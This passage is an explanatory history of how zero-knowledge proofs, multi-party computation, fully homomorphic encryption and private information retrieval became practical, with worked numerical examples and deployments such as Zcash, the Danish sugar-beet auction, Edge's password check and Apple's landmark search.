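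Pepper started from a 2007 design by Yuval Ishai, Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky. It used a PCP so regular that the prover can calculate any entry on request and never has to write out the whole proof. To commit her to one proof, the verifier first sends an encrypted random question, which she answers without being able to read it. Her later answers must be consistent with the first answer. This design was far simpler than its predecessors, but a direct implementation would still have taken more than 100 trillion years to run.

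Setty and colleagues reduced the cost in several steps:

- They described the computation with arithmetic on whole numbers instead of logical operations on single bits. This cut the number of values to encode by about four orders of magnitude. The prover's work grows with the square of that number, so it fell by eight.
- They treated each row-by-column product as a single step, which for 400 × 400 matrices saved another factor of 160,000.
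- They redesigned the commitment so that one encrypted question covered about a thousand ordinary ones.
- They dropped from the proof every product that the prover didn't need for the multiplication anyway, which saved two or three further orders of magnitude.
- They reused the same questions for a large batch of multiplications, since writing the questions took the verifier at least as long as doing one multiplication himself.

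Altogether they reduced the computation required by a factor of about 10²⁰. One 400 × 400 matrix product now took the verifier 1.1 seconds and the prover 1.6 hours, averaged over a large batch. The factor somewhat exaggerates the progress, because nobody would have built the baseline version. Verification also saved time only if the product had to be computed in exact arithmetic, which would have taken the verifier about three seconds, judging by timings that Walfish and Blumberg later published for smaller matrices. But almost all of the gain came from better mathematics and programming rather than faster hardware.

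### Interaction without cryptography

Other researchers kept the interaction between prover and verifier. Earlier interactive proofs could handle very hard problems, but the honest prover needed more than polynomial time even for easy ones. In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave the first interactive proof with a polynomial-time prover for a broad class of ordinary computations.

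The GKR protocol arranges the computation in layers, from the input up to the answer. The prover states the answer. Through a series of random questions, the verifier reduces this to a claim about the value, at one random point, of a polynomial that encodes the layer below. The verifier repeats this for each layer down to the input, which he can check himself. A prover who starts with a false answer has to keep making false claims to support it, and at the bottom the verifier sees that the last one is false. The protocol works best for computations with few layers, meaning those that many machines could do in parallel. Its soundness doesn't depend on cryptography, so no amount of computing power helps a cheating prover.

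A straightforward GKR prover takes time proportional to S³ for a computation with S steps. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced this to S·log S in 2012, and *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) reduced it to S for computations with a regular structure. Ignoring constant factors, a computation with a million steps would take the straightforward prover 10¹⁸ operations, the 2012 version 20 million and the 2013 version one million. In Thaler's experiments, his prover ran at least 200 times faster than the 2012 version and less than ten times slower than a program that did the same computation without proving anything. But his method didn't suit programs with many branches and comparisons.

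### Pinocchio and the hidden question

Ginger, Pepper's successor, added a compiler and could handle comparisons, but general programs needed a more flexible encoding. In 2013, a system called Zaatar used a new encoding by Rosario Gennaro and colleagues, similar to the one in the worked example, to extend the method to a much wider range of programs.

Parno and colleagues built Pinocchio on the same encoding but changed how the prover is queried. In a setup phase, someone picks the random value of t and publishes it in a disguised form. The prover can use this form to evaluate her polynomials at t, but nobody can feasibly recover t from it. One setup serves for every later run of the same program.

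A Pinocchio proof was 288 bytes long, whatever the program. Checking it took about 10 milliseconds, which was 100,000 to 10 million times faster than in earlier general systems. The prover's work fell by a factor of 19 to 60. Adding zero knowledge, which let the prover keep some of the inputs secret, made generating the proof only about 0.1% slower.

Walfish and Blumberg then compared the systems on the same machines, using 128 × 128 matrices. They extrapolated the break-even points and all of TinyRAM's figures from smaller runs.

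| System | Verifier's time per product | Verifier's setup time | Products before checking is cheaper than computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof, exact arithmetic | 103 ms | None | Not applicable |
| Thaler's version of GKR | 12 ms | None | 1 |
| Zaatar | 26 ms | Minutes | Thousands |
| Pinocchio | 10 ms | Minutes | Thousands |
| Ginger | 14 ms | About a day | 980,000 |
| TinyRAM | 10 ms | About nine months | 265 million |

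TinyRAM performed so badly because it encodes every step of a simulated processor, which lets it prove the correct execution of almost any program written in C. More general systems tended to require more computation.

Parno and colleagues reported that, for some programs, checking a Pinocchio proof was faster than running the program. Walfish and Blumberg pointed out that such results depended on comparison with a slow way of running the program. Using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a computer could multiply the test matrices in 3.5 milliseconds, less time than any of the proof systems needed to check the answer. For general programs, producing a proof took several orders of magnitude more work than running the program. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys" but expected real applications within a few years.

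### Zcash and rollups

They were right about the timing, but they thought the natural market was cloud computing, where customers pay strangers to run programs. The application turned out to be an anonymous version of Bitcoin, which they had mentioned only as speculation.

Bitcoin's ledger is public, and investigators had learned to trace payments to real people. In October 2016, a group of academics and the entrepreneur Zooko Wilcox launched a private alternative, Zcash. *A brief history of zero-knowledge proofs* (Weiss, 2023) calls it perhaps the first large-scale system in which people outside academia could use these proofs every day. Someone who makes a private payment in Zcash proves that she owns a coin recorded in the ledger, that she hasn't already spent it and that the amounts balance, without revealing which coin or how much she is paying. Zcash's original design was based on Pinocchio,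 according to *Pinocchio*, eid-privacy's summary of the 2013 paper.

At first a private payment took a desktop computer about 40 seconds and three gigabytes of memory. An upgrade in 2018 cut this to a few seconds and about 40 megabytes, which made private payments possible on phones.

For general programs, the delay from theory to product was 24 years, counting from Kilian's 1992 argument to the launch of Zcash, or 30 years counting from the 1986 zero-knowledge proof by map colouring. But the encoding that made Pinocchio possible was only about four years old when Zcash launched, so most of the delay came before anyone had the theorem that Zcash used.

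Zcash also had to protect the hidden value of t. In the worked example, a prover who knew that the verifier would choose t = 10 could claim an answer of 85 and offer 31.875 as the quotient. Since 31.875 × 9 × 8 = 2,295, the check would pass. Anyone who learned Zcash's secret value could similarly have created coins from nothing. Its founders therefore split the job of generating the value among several people in different places and destroyed the equipment afterwards. They took an angle grinder to one of the computers and burned the remains. By about 2019 cryptographers had systems that could reuse one setup for any program, or that needed no secret setup at all. (Researchers later found serious flaws in some deployed systems, including Zcash's first one.)

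The next use depended less on secrecy than on proofs that take little computation to check. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, thousands of computers repeat every transaction to check that it is valid. In one type of *rollup*, a single operator processes a large batch of transactions elsewhere and posts a short proof that it did so correctly. The other computers check only the proof. Weiss points out that most rollups of this type don't hide anything.

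Rollups can reduce total computation even when producing a proof takes far more work than the computation itself. Suppose 10,000 computers would otherwise each process the same batch. If one prover does 1,000 times the normal work and the rest do almost none, the total falls by 90%. A cloud customer who wants to check one computation gets no such saving, and could simply run it twice on machines from different companies.

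Proving a computation still takes far more computing power than running it. In May 2025 Succinct, a company that makes proof software, reported proving 93% of a large sample of Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds each, the interval between new blocks, using a cluster of about 200 graphics cards. An ordinary computer can process such a block in well under a second, so proving it takes thousands of times as much machine time. Researchers are now adapting the same tools to prove which AI model produced an answer.

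### Proving your age with a phone

Blockchain developers could design their systems around the proofs, but governments have already issued digital identity cards signed with standard methods that earlier proof systems handled slowly. Someone who wants to show a website that she is over 18 without revealing her card has to prove that she holds one with a valid government signature and an early enough date of birth.

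Matteo Frigo and Abhi Shelat at Google designed a system called Longfellow for this purpose. It combines GKR's polynomial questions with hash-based commitments, as in Kilian's argument, so it needs no secret setup. In 2024 they reported that a phone could produce the whole proof in about 1.2 seconds. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the web-security service Let's Encrypt, has written its own version and says that Longfellow works with existing credentials and is fast enough for the internet. In *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*, Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat told an internet standards meeting that governments don't have to issue new cards.

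Google began adding these age checks to its Wallet app in April 2025, according to *Google Improves Age Verification in Google Wallet* (Brome, 2025). That July, Germany's Sparkasse savings banks, which have more than 50 million customers, announced a wallet-based age check (Stapelberg, 2025, *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*). Two days later Google published the code, which *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* (Stapelberg, 2025) presented as part of the same effort. More people have access to such a service than have used it.

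Laws created much of the demand. Britain requires some websites to check their visitors' ages, and the European Union is designing a digital identity wallet. Frigo and colleagues cite a data breach at the chat service Discord as an example of the risk when companies check ages by simpler means. Two independent security reviews of the software were still under way in September 2025, after its public release, according to Google's *Longfellow ZK* (2025). On 2 September 2026 Google handed the library to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe. Shelat (2026), in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital*, said this would let others audit the library and adopt it as a standard for digital identity.

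## How computing on encrypted and shared data became practical

Cryptographers have also found ways for computers to work on data they can't read, whereas a computer that only proves it ran a program correctly still has to read the program's data. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In private information retrieval (PIR), a narrower task, someone fetches a record from a database without revealing which one.

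Theorists proved secure multi-party computation (MPC) possible in the 1980s, private information retrieval (PIR) in the 1990s and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) in 2009. People outside research now use all three, but mostly for small, simple jobs that keep the cryptography's overhead low.

### Splitting numbers among three servers

In 1982 Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. By 1986 he had a method for any computation on two people's inputs, and a year later Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended the result to any number of people. In 1988 two other groups found versions that don't rely on any problem being hard to solve, as long as enough of the parties are honest.

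Suppose Ann has the number 6, Ben has the number 7, and they want three servers to calculate with both using the 1988 approach. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Ann picks a random slope, say 20, and gives each server a different point on the line 6 + 20t. Ben does the same with 7 + 50t.

| | Server 1 (t = 1) | Server 2 (t = 2) | Server 3 (t = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
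| Ann's shares | 26 | 46 | 66 |
| Ben's shares | 57 | 6 | 56 |
| Sum of the two | 83 | 52 | 21 |
| Product of the two | 68 | 74 | 60 |

A single server's share reveals nothing about Ann's number, because for every possible number exactly one slope would have produced that share. Two servers could combine their shares to find the line and its value at t = 0, which is Ann's number, so she has to trust that no two of them will collude.

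To add the numbers, each server adds its own two shares. The results lie on the line 13 + 70t, which hides the sum, 13. To multiply, each server multiplies its two shares, but the product of two lines is a parabola, so finding its value at t = 0 takes all three points. That value is three times the first point, minus three times the second, plus the third, which here is 204 − 222 + 60 = 42.

Before the servers can multiply again, they have to move the 42 back onto a line. Each server splits its product along a new random line, sends the pieces to the others, and uses the same formula to combine the pieces it receives.

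Additions and multiplications are enough for any computation, since for bits x and y, "x and y" is xy and "not x" is 1 − x. The servers can add without communicating, but they must exchange messages for every multiplication. If the servers are 20 milliseconds apart, 1,000 multiplications in sequence, each needing the previous result, take at least 20 seconds, however fast the servers are.

Yao's method avoids these delays. Alice writes the computation as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random keys for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, she encrypts the correct output key under each of the four possible pairs of input keys. Bob holds one key per input wire, so he can decrypt only one of the four entries. That gives him a key for the gate's output wire, but he doesn't know which bit it stands for. He can evaluate the whole circuit without contacting Alice again, but she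 has to send him several encrypted entries for every gate.

### Fairplay and the sugar-beet auction

In 2004, Dahlia Malkhi and three colleagues released Fairplay, the first full system for running Yao's method. It translated programs in a simple language into circuits. Comparing two fortunes took 254 gates and a little over a second on a local network. Finding the median of two lists of ten numbers took 4,383 gates and about seven seconds, whereas an ordinary program does either task almost instantly.

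The first large production use was an auction in Denmark in January 2008. Danisco, the country's only sugar producer, bought beets under contracts that entitled each farmer to deliver a certain amount. After the European Union cut its support for sugar, many farmers wanted to trade these contracts. They didn't want Danisco to see their bids, which showed how profitable their farms were and which Danisco could have exploited in later price negotiations. Hiring a consultancy to run the auction would have been expensive.

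Instead, Danisco, the growers' association and a group of researchers each ran one server. About 1,200 farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at each of up to 4,000 prices, and their computers split the figures into shares like Ann's and Ben's. The servers only had to find the price at which supply met demand. They could total the bids without exchanging messages. Because supply rises with the price and demand falls, they could then find that price by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 12 comparisons for 4,000 prices. The computation took around half an hour, and the farmers traded rights to about 25,000 tonnes of beets.

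The delay from the general theorem of 1987 was therefore about 21 years. The auction used general methods, but the task suited them unusually well because it consisted almost entirely of additions and a half-hour wait for the result was acceptable.

### Keys and statistics

MPC has since become much faster. Cryptographers often measure progress with AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. In 2009 one block took about seven seconds with Yao's method, and by 2011 it took 0.2 seconds. In 2016 Toshinori Araki and colleagues computed 1.3 million blocks a second on three 20-core servers, using a secret-sharing method in which each server sends one bit for each "and" gate. The basic version protects data from server operators who follow the protocol but try to learn the data. Without MPC, the same 60 cores could encrypt several thousand times as many blocks.

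One common application is protecting secret keys. A company that holds cryptocurrency can lose all of it if a thief copies a single key, so it splits the key among several machines that sign payments together. Splitting a key this way takes little computation with RSA signatures. To sign the number 2 with the secret exponent 7, modulo 33, a computer computes 2⁷ = 128 and keeps the remainder, 29. If one machine holds 3 and another holds 4, they can compute 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16 separately. Multiplying these gives 128, and neither machine holds the 7. The signatures that most cryptocurrencies use are harder to split, and cryptographers found practical protocols for them only around 2017 and 2018. In 2021 PayPal and Coinbase each announced that it was buying a company that made such software.

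Another application is collecting statistics. Since the mid-2010s, employers in Boston have used MPC to measure the pay gap between men and women without revealing their payrolls. During the Covid-19 pandemic, phones with Apple and Google's exposure-notification system could split their usage figures between two servers, one of which ISRG ran. Both tasks consist mainly of addition. In *Rethinking System Design for Expressive Cryptography*, Kumar (2023) mentions that Meta uses MPC in its advertising business, but describes the adoption of both MPC and FHE as "limited to incipient and isolated deployments".

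### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

MPC needs at least two parties who won't collude, while FHE needs only one server, which nobody has to trust with the data. The idea of FHE grew out of the property of RSA that would let a cheating bidder double a rival's encrypted bid without reading it. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether an encryption scheme could allow every possible computation on encrypted data. RSA allows multiplication but not addition, and for three decades nobody found a secure scheme that allowed unlimited amounts of both.

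Craig Gentry, then at Stanford and IBM, published the first plausible fully homomorphic encryption scheme in 2009, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*. His *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* explains a simpler version that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit, you pick a small random number, called the *noise*, that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and add a random multiple of p. Anyone who knows p can subtract the nearest multiple of p and check whether the remainder is even or odd. As far as anyone knows, it is very hard to find p from the encrypted numbers alone.

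If p = 101, two possible encryptions of the bit 1 are 5 + 40 × 101 = 4,045 and 7 + 33 × 101 = 3,340.

- Their sum is 7,385, which is 12 more than a multiple of 101. Since 12 is even, it decrypts to 0, which is the last binary digit of 1 + 1.
- Their product is 13,510,300, which is 35 more than a multiple of 101. Since 35 is odd, it decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1.

Multiplying the product by a third encryption of 1, with noise 3, raises the noise to 3 × 35 = 105, which is larger than p. The nearest multiple of 101 is then 4 away, so the result decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

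A bigger p leaves more room for noise. For a security level λ, Gentry suggests λ bits for fresh noise, λ² bits for p, and λ⁵ bits for the number that multiplies p. With λ = 100, you can multiply just under 100 fresh ciphertexts before decryption may fail, but each encrypted bit takes up ten billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. That size is still polynomial in λ, so it satisfies the theorem.

### How bootstrapping removes the noise

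Decrypting a number removes its noise, but if the server did this, it would have access to the data. Gentry's solution was to give the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. Decryption is itself a computation, so the server can run it on encrypted data. The output is a new encryption of the same bit, and its only noise comes from running the decryption procedure. This step is called *bootstrapping*. If the remaining noise is low enough to allow at least one more operation, the server can alternate between computing and bootstrapping indefinitely.

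Gentry compares computing on encrypted data to a jeweller's staff assembling rings inside locked glove boxes. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the jeweller gives each worker a second box that contains the key to the first. When the first box's gloves stiffen, the worker puts that box inside the second, unlocks it there and continues with the second box's gloves.

The simple scheme couldn't quite do this, because decryption involves dividing a very long number by p, which creates too much noise. Gentry therefore published a hint, a long list of numbers, a few of which secretly add up to about 1/p. Whoever encrypts the data uses the hint to do most of the division in advance, so the server only has to add up a fairly short list. The security proof then also relies on the assumption that nobody can work out which numbers in the hint add up to about 1/p. Unless the user creates a new key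 for every layer of the computation, the proof also relies on the assumption that it is safe to publish an encryption of the key under itself.

Bootstrapping in Gentry's original scheme looked tolerably fast in theory. He calculated that, ignoring smaller factors, it took on the order of λ⁶ steps, about as many as an RSA decryption at the same level of security.

The first attempt to run the scheme failed. In 2010 Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren implemented the limited arithmetic, but they estimated that bootstrapping would require lattices (the grids of points the original scheme relies on) of about 130 million dimensions, and they couldn't generate keys for more than 2,048 dimensions. A year later, in *Implementing Gentry’s Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, Gentry and Halevi simplified decryption enough that their largest setting needed only 32,768 dimensions. The public key was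 2.3 gigabytes, and one bootstrapping took half an hour. At one bootstrapping per logic gate, a computation with a million gates would have taken 57 years.

### Packing and other improvements

From 2011, Zvika Brakerski, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and others designed schemes that don't need Gentry's hint and in which noise grows much more slowly. A user who knows in advance how many multiplications a task requires can choose a key large enough to hold all the noise, and skip bootstrapping.

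Cryptographers also learned to pack many values into one ciphertext, so that a single operation acts on all of them. Gentry, Halevi and Smart proved in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Polylog Overhead* that if a computation has enough parallel steps to fill the ciphertexts, the extra work per step grows only as a power of log λ. Among the most popular later schemes, BFV and BGV compute exactly and suit database lookups, while CKKS gives approximate results and suits decimal numbers, according to Microsoft.

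AES also became a standard test for computing on encrypted data. In 2012 Gentry, Halevi and Smart ran it in about 36 hours, without bootstrapping. The run processed 54 blocks, an average of 40 minutes each. (Belaïd, Bon and colleagues give 17.5 minutes for the 2012 work in *Further Improvements in AES Execution over TFHE*, but that figure matches a later rerun with better software.) Doroz (2014) reported a 31-hour run that processed 2,048 blocks. Belaïd and colleagues needed 32 seconds for a single block on one laptop core, down from 270 seconds for the 2023 method they started from. They tested both on the same machine, so better methods account for the whole improvement. More recently, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran AES on a powerful graphics card in *Latency-Aware, High-Throughput Homomorphic AES Evaluation with CKKS*.

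| Year | Source | Time for one run | Blocks per run | Time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Gentry, Halevi and Smart | 36 hours | 54 | 40 minutes |
| 2014 | Doroz | 31 hours | 2,048 | 55 seconds |
| 2025 | Belaïd and colleagues | 32 seconds | 1 | 32 seconds |
| 2026 | Kim and colleagues, fastest single block | 26 milliseconds | 1 | 26 milliseconds |
| 2026 | Kim and colleagues, largest batch | About 0.14 seconds | 2,048 | 0.07 milliseconds |

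Bootstrapping also became faster. In 2015, Ducas and Micciancio cut the time from about six minutes to half a second, though the slower method refreshed a whole batch of values at once. Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond* reports a time under a millisecond for four-bit values on graphics processors.

### How slow it still is

Kim and colleagues' largest batch ran at 238 kilobytes a second. A single laptop core with built-in AES instructions encrypts several gigabytes a second, roughly ten thousand times as much.

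Small machine-learning models fare slightly better. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, describes Google's software for converting ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. A model for detecting credit-card fraud, so small that it needs no bootstrapping, took two seconds on one processor core, 4,000 times as long as the half a millisecond the unencrypted version took. A model that spots spoken keywords took 20 minutes. A recommendation model took five minutes on one core but about half a second on a graphics card. Kun calculates a 50-fold slowdown by comparing the graphics-card time with ten milliseconds for the unencrypted model, but the unencrypted model ran on an ordinary processor, so much of the improvement comes from using a more powerful machine. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*,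 however, call existing systems for large language models "far from practical deployment".

Programs that make many decisions slow down most on encrypted data. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, an ordinary program checks the middle entry, discards half the list and repeats, which takes about 20 steps. A server that did this on encrypted data would have to know which half to discard, and that would reveal something about the name. It therefore has to process all million entries, as Gentry pointed out. *SoK* (Guan et al., 2026), a survey of more than 125 works, concludes that fully homomorphic encryption is a different way of computing, because the program can never choose its steps based on the data. Faster arithmetic doesn't remove this limitation.

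Dedicated chips could reduce the remaining slowdown. In February 2026 Intel demonstrated a prototype called Heracles. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, the chip performs the basic operations of FHE 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor. All About Industries' *Intel shows functional FHE accelerator for calculations on encrypted data* reports that a demonstration query took 14 microseconds instead of 15 milliseconds. If whole programs sped up this much, a slowdown of 10,000 times would fall to less than ten. But ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* treats the chip mainly as a proof of concept, because few people have FHE workloads to run on it.

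### The case against private lookups

Suppose a woman gets a call from an unknown number and wants to know who it is. A company has a directory of businesses, but she doesn't want the company to know who calls her. Her phone could download the whole directory and look up the number itself. This is perfectly private, and any other method of private lookup has to improve on it.

In 1995 Benny Chor, Goldreich, Eyal Kushilevitz and Madhu Sudan proved that with a single server and perfect privacy, no method can send less data than the full download. Two servers that don't talk to each other can do far better. Arrange the database as a grid of bits:

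| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

You want the bit in row B, column 2. You pick a random set of columns, say 1 and 3, and send it to one server. You send the other server the same set with column 2 switched, so 1, 2 and 3. For every row, each server returns whether the columns you sent it contain an odd or even number of 1s. For row B, the answers are "odd" and "even". They differ, so the bit you want is a 1. Each server receives only a random set of columns. For a database of a million bits, you exchange 4,000 bits instead of downloading a million.

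In 1997 Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky showed how to retrieve a bit privately from a database on only one server. You send the server one large number per column. All of them are squares modulo N except the one for the column you want. This gives up perfect privacy, since your choice stays hidden only if it is hard to tell which number is the exception without knowing the factors of N. For each row, the server multiplies together the numbers for the columns that contain a 1. The product for your row is a square if your bit is 0 and a non-square if it is 1.

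The method saves communication but takes a lot of computation. In 2007 Radu Sion and Bogdan Carbunar compared such methods with simply downloading the database and found that downloading was faster by orders of magnitude. As a rough example, if one multiplication of thousand-bit numbers takes a microsecond, the server can process about a million bits of the database per second, while a home connection of ten megabits per second could deliver ten times as much. Since processors and networks were both getting faster, Sion and Carbunar expected downloading to stay faster on ordinary hardware for the foreseeable future. They didn't say that it always would, and they hoped their results would encourage more practical designs. But others often cited the paper as evidence that PIR was impractical.

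It took four years for someone to overturn that conclusion. In 2011 Femi Olumofin and Ian Goldberg tested methods that Sion and Carbunar had left out. Two of them used several servers. The other was a single-server method based on lattices, which Carlos Aguilar-Melchor and Philippe Gaborit had proposed in 2007 and which replaced multiplications of huge numbers with simpler arithmetic. All three answered queries between 10 and 1,000 times faster than the full download. (Cryptanalysts later broke the lattice method, but others with better security proofs replaced it.)

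SimplePIR, which Alexandra Henzinger and colleagues published in 2023, needs less than one 32-bit multiplication per byte of the database. One processor core can search about ten gigabytes a second, about 80,000 times the rate in the rough calculation above. For a one-gigabyte database, the user first downloads 121 megabytes of preparatory data, and each lookup then transfers about 242 kilobytes.

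Sion and Carbunar were right about the methods they measured, but their forecast failed because they assumed that future methods would need similar arithmetic. A better method already existed in the year they published. Measuring a method's running time can show that it is too slow to use today, but a forecast also needs a reason why no faster method could exist. Theorists could prove only that the server has to process every record, since skipping one would reveal that the user didn't want it. They had not proved how much work each record needs.

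### Lookups in browsers and phones

In January 2021 Microsoft's Edge browser began using homomorphic encryption to check whether a user's saved passwords had appeared in a data breach. Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor* calls this the company's first consumer application of the technology. The browser turns the username and password into a number x, encrypts it and sends it to the server. If the server's list of stolen passwords contains the numbers 3, 8 and 12, the server computes (x − 3)(x − 8)(x − 12) and multiplies the result by a random number. The browser decrypts the answer and gets zero if x is on the list, or a meaningless number otherwise.

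Multiplying billions of factors would take too long and create too much noise. The browser therefore also sends two bytes computed from the username, and the server searches only the matching part of the list. This reveals a little about the username, but in Microsoft's example it reduces the entries to search from four billion to about 60,000. In the research behind the feature, the user's device also sends encrypted powers of x, so the server does fewer multiplications in sequence.

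FHE therefore took about 12 years to go from Gentry's construction to practical use, or 43 years counting from the question posed in 1978. But Microsoft's encryption library didn't include bootstrapping, the step that makes the encryption *fully* homomorphic. Edge needed only the limited arithmetic that is possible without it.

Apple began using similar encryption for private lookups in 2024, which puts the delay between theory and use at about 27 years for single-server private information retrieval (PIR). In an article that October, Apple described using PIR to identify callers, show a company's logo next to its emails, and check websites against a list of adult content. Each feature looks up one item in a list that the server already holds unencrypted, so only the user's query has to be encrypted.

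Apple also uses homomorphic encryption to recognise landmarks in people's photos. The phone converts part of a photo into a list of numbers, and the server compares this list with each entry in its index by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the results. Rishi and Mughees (2025), in *Apple’s Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, calculated that downloading the index would take 1.2 gigabytes for five million entries and 12 gigabytes for 50 million, which is too much for a phone. The best earlier method they considered could answer 909 queries a second on 10,000 processor cores, using 17.4 megabytes per query. They needed tens of thousands of queries a second, using less than one megabyte per query.

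The system became practical by no longer processing the entire index. The phone works out which group of similar landmarks to search and tells the server. Because that choice could reveal something about the photo, phones mix in fake queries and send everything through a relay that conceals their internet addresses. The guarantee is weaker than that of pure PIR. Roughly, nothing the server sees should be more than about 2.2 times as likely with one photo library as with another. In return, the system handled over 25,000 queries a second at 0.56 megabytes each, again assuming 10,000 cores. That is about 0.4 seconds of one core's time per query, including the fake ones. By March 2025, Apple had features using homomorphic encryption on more than a billion devices.

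## Results that stalled and guarantees that were weakened

Zero-knowledge proofs, multi-party computation and encrypted computation all eventually reached the public, but a history of only these successes would be misleading. Program obfuscation still has no practical version 25 years after theorists defined it. Digital cash worked well in the 1990s, but few people wanted it. Even the successes usually came with a weaker guarantee than the original theorem, and in 2026 AI systems began to undermine some of the assumptions behind such guarantees.

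### Program obfuscation

A company may want to sell a program without letting buyers see how it works. Programmers have long scrambled their code for this purpose, but others have found ways to unscramble it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues asked whether cryptography could protect code better. Their strongest definition required that someone with the scrambled code learn nothing she couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of her choice.

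They proved that no general method can achieve this, by designing a program that gives itself away. It contains three long random numbers, a, b and s, and does two things:

- Given a number, it returns b if the number is a, and 0 otherwise.
- Given another program, it runs that program on a. If the result is b, it returns s.

Someone who can only send inputs to the program over the internet would have to guess a or b, and has practically no chance of ever seeing s. But someone who holds the code, however scrambled, can give the program a copy of itself. The copy returns b, and out comes s. (The full proof also has to deal with programs that are too long to serve as their own input.)

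Barak and his colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated program came from. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. Secrecy isn't part of the definition, so the uses of such obfuscation aren't obvious, but in 2013 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to build public-key encryption and much else from it. The same year, Sahai, Waters, Craig Gentry and three others published the first candidate method for obfuscating any program this way.

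The candidate relied on a new tool called multilinear maps, and nobody could show that breaking them was as hard as solving any well-studied problem. Cryptanalysts broke most versions within about three years. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai found a construction based on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. One of those assumptions concerns elliptic curves and would fail against a large quantum computer.

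The first attempts to run an obfuscator went badly. In 2014 Daniel Apon and three colleagues published a challenge, a 25-gigabyte program that checked whether its input was a certain secret 14-bit number. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues found the number in 19 minutes on 21 PCs by trying candidates and reusing calculations that the candidates shared. There are only 16,384 14-bit numbers, so a complete table of the program's answers would fit in two kilobytes. That table would be a perfect indistinguishability obfuscation, because any two programs with the same outputs have the same table. Obfuscation becomes useful only when a program has far too many inputs to list, and the 2014 method was far from handling such programs.

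The 2020 construction rests on assumptions that researchers trust more, but it is very hard to run. It needs a layer of encryption for each bit of input, and each layer has to carry out the encryption for the next one. In 2025 Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi proposed Diamond iO, a design that replaces the layers with much simpler matrix operations. They described obfuscation as still impractical, and their security proof needs a new assumption that few people have tested. So far, researchers have mostly had to choose between assumptions they trust and a program they might be able to run.

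### An optimal algorithm nobody uses

In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n·log n steps, which most experts believe is the best possible. Their proof covers only numbers with at least 2 to the power 1729¹² digits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

They made little effort to lower this threshold, but even a much lower one wouldn't help most programmers. For very large numbers, software already uses a method from 1971 that takes n·log n·log log n steps. For a number with a billion binary digits, log log n is about five, so the new method is at most five times faster, and it has no advantage if each of its steps takes five times as long. There was almost nothing to gain from better engineering here, compared with more than 20 orders of magnitude for the proof systems of the 2010s.

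### Digital cash

In 1982 David Chaum described electronic coins that a bank can verify but can't trace. His method, the *blind signature*, needs only ordinary RSA arithmetic. Suppose the bank signs a number by raising it to the secret power 7, modulo 33, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, also modulo 33. A customer wants a signature on coin number 2 without showing the bank the number.

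- She picks a random number, 5. Its cube is 125, which leaves 26. She multiplies this by 2 to get 52, which leaves 19, and sends 19 to the bank.
- The bank raises 19 to the seventh power, gets 13, and takes a dollar from her account.
- She divides 13 by 5, modulo 33, and gets 29. This is the bank's signature on 2, since 29³ leaves 2.

When a shop deposits the coin, the bank can check the signature and make sure nobody has already spent coin 2. But it can't connect the coin with the 19 it signed, because other coins combined with different random numbers would also have produced 19.

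A home computer of the 1990s could do this in a moment. Chaum founded a company, DigiCash, and a bank in St Louis began issuing its coins in 1995. After three years, about 5,000 customers and 300 merchants used them, and in 1998 DigiCash went bankrupt. Chaum blamed the difficulty of attracting shops and customers when each group was waiting for the other. People could also pay by credit card, and few cared enough about privacy to switch.

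Blind signatures returned to use in 2022, when Apple began using them to let a phone show a website that it isn't a bot without identifying its owner. The mathematics had been ready for 40 years, but commercial worries had held it back, as they did OpenAI's text watermark.

### What the working versions gave up

The version people use is usually faster than the one theorists first proved possible, but its guarantee is weaker or different.

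| Original result | Version in use | What its users have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Short proofs without a secret setup (1990s) | Zcash's first version | The founders had to destroy a secret that would have let them create coins |
| Interactive proofs that no amount of computing power can cheat (2008) | Google's age checks | A hash function chooses the verifier's questions, and the prover's computing power must be limited |
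| Unlimited computation on encrypted data (2009) | Edge's password check | The server can do only a limited number of multiplications, and it learns two bytes computed from the username |
| Private lookup that hides the whole query (1997) | Apple's landmark search | The server learns which group of landmarks to search, although fake queries obscure this |

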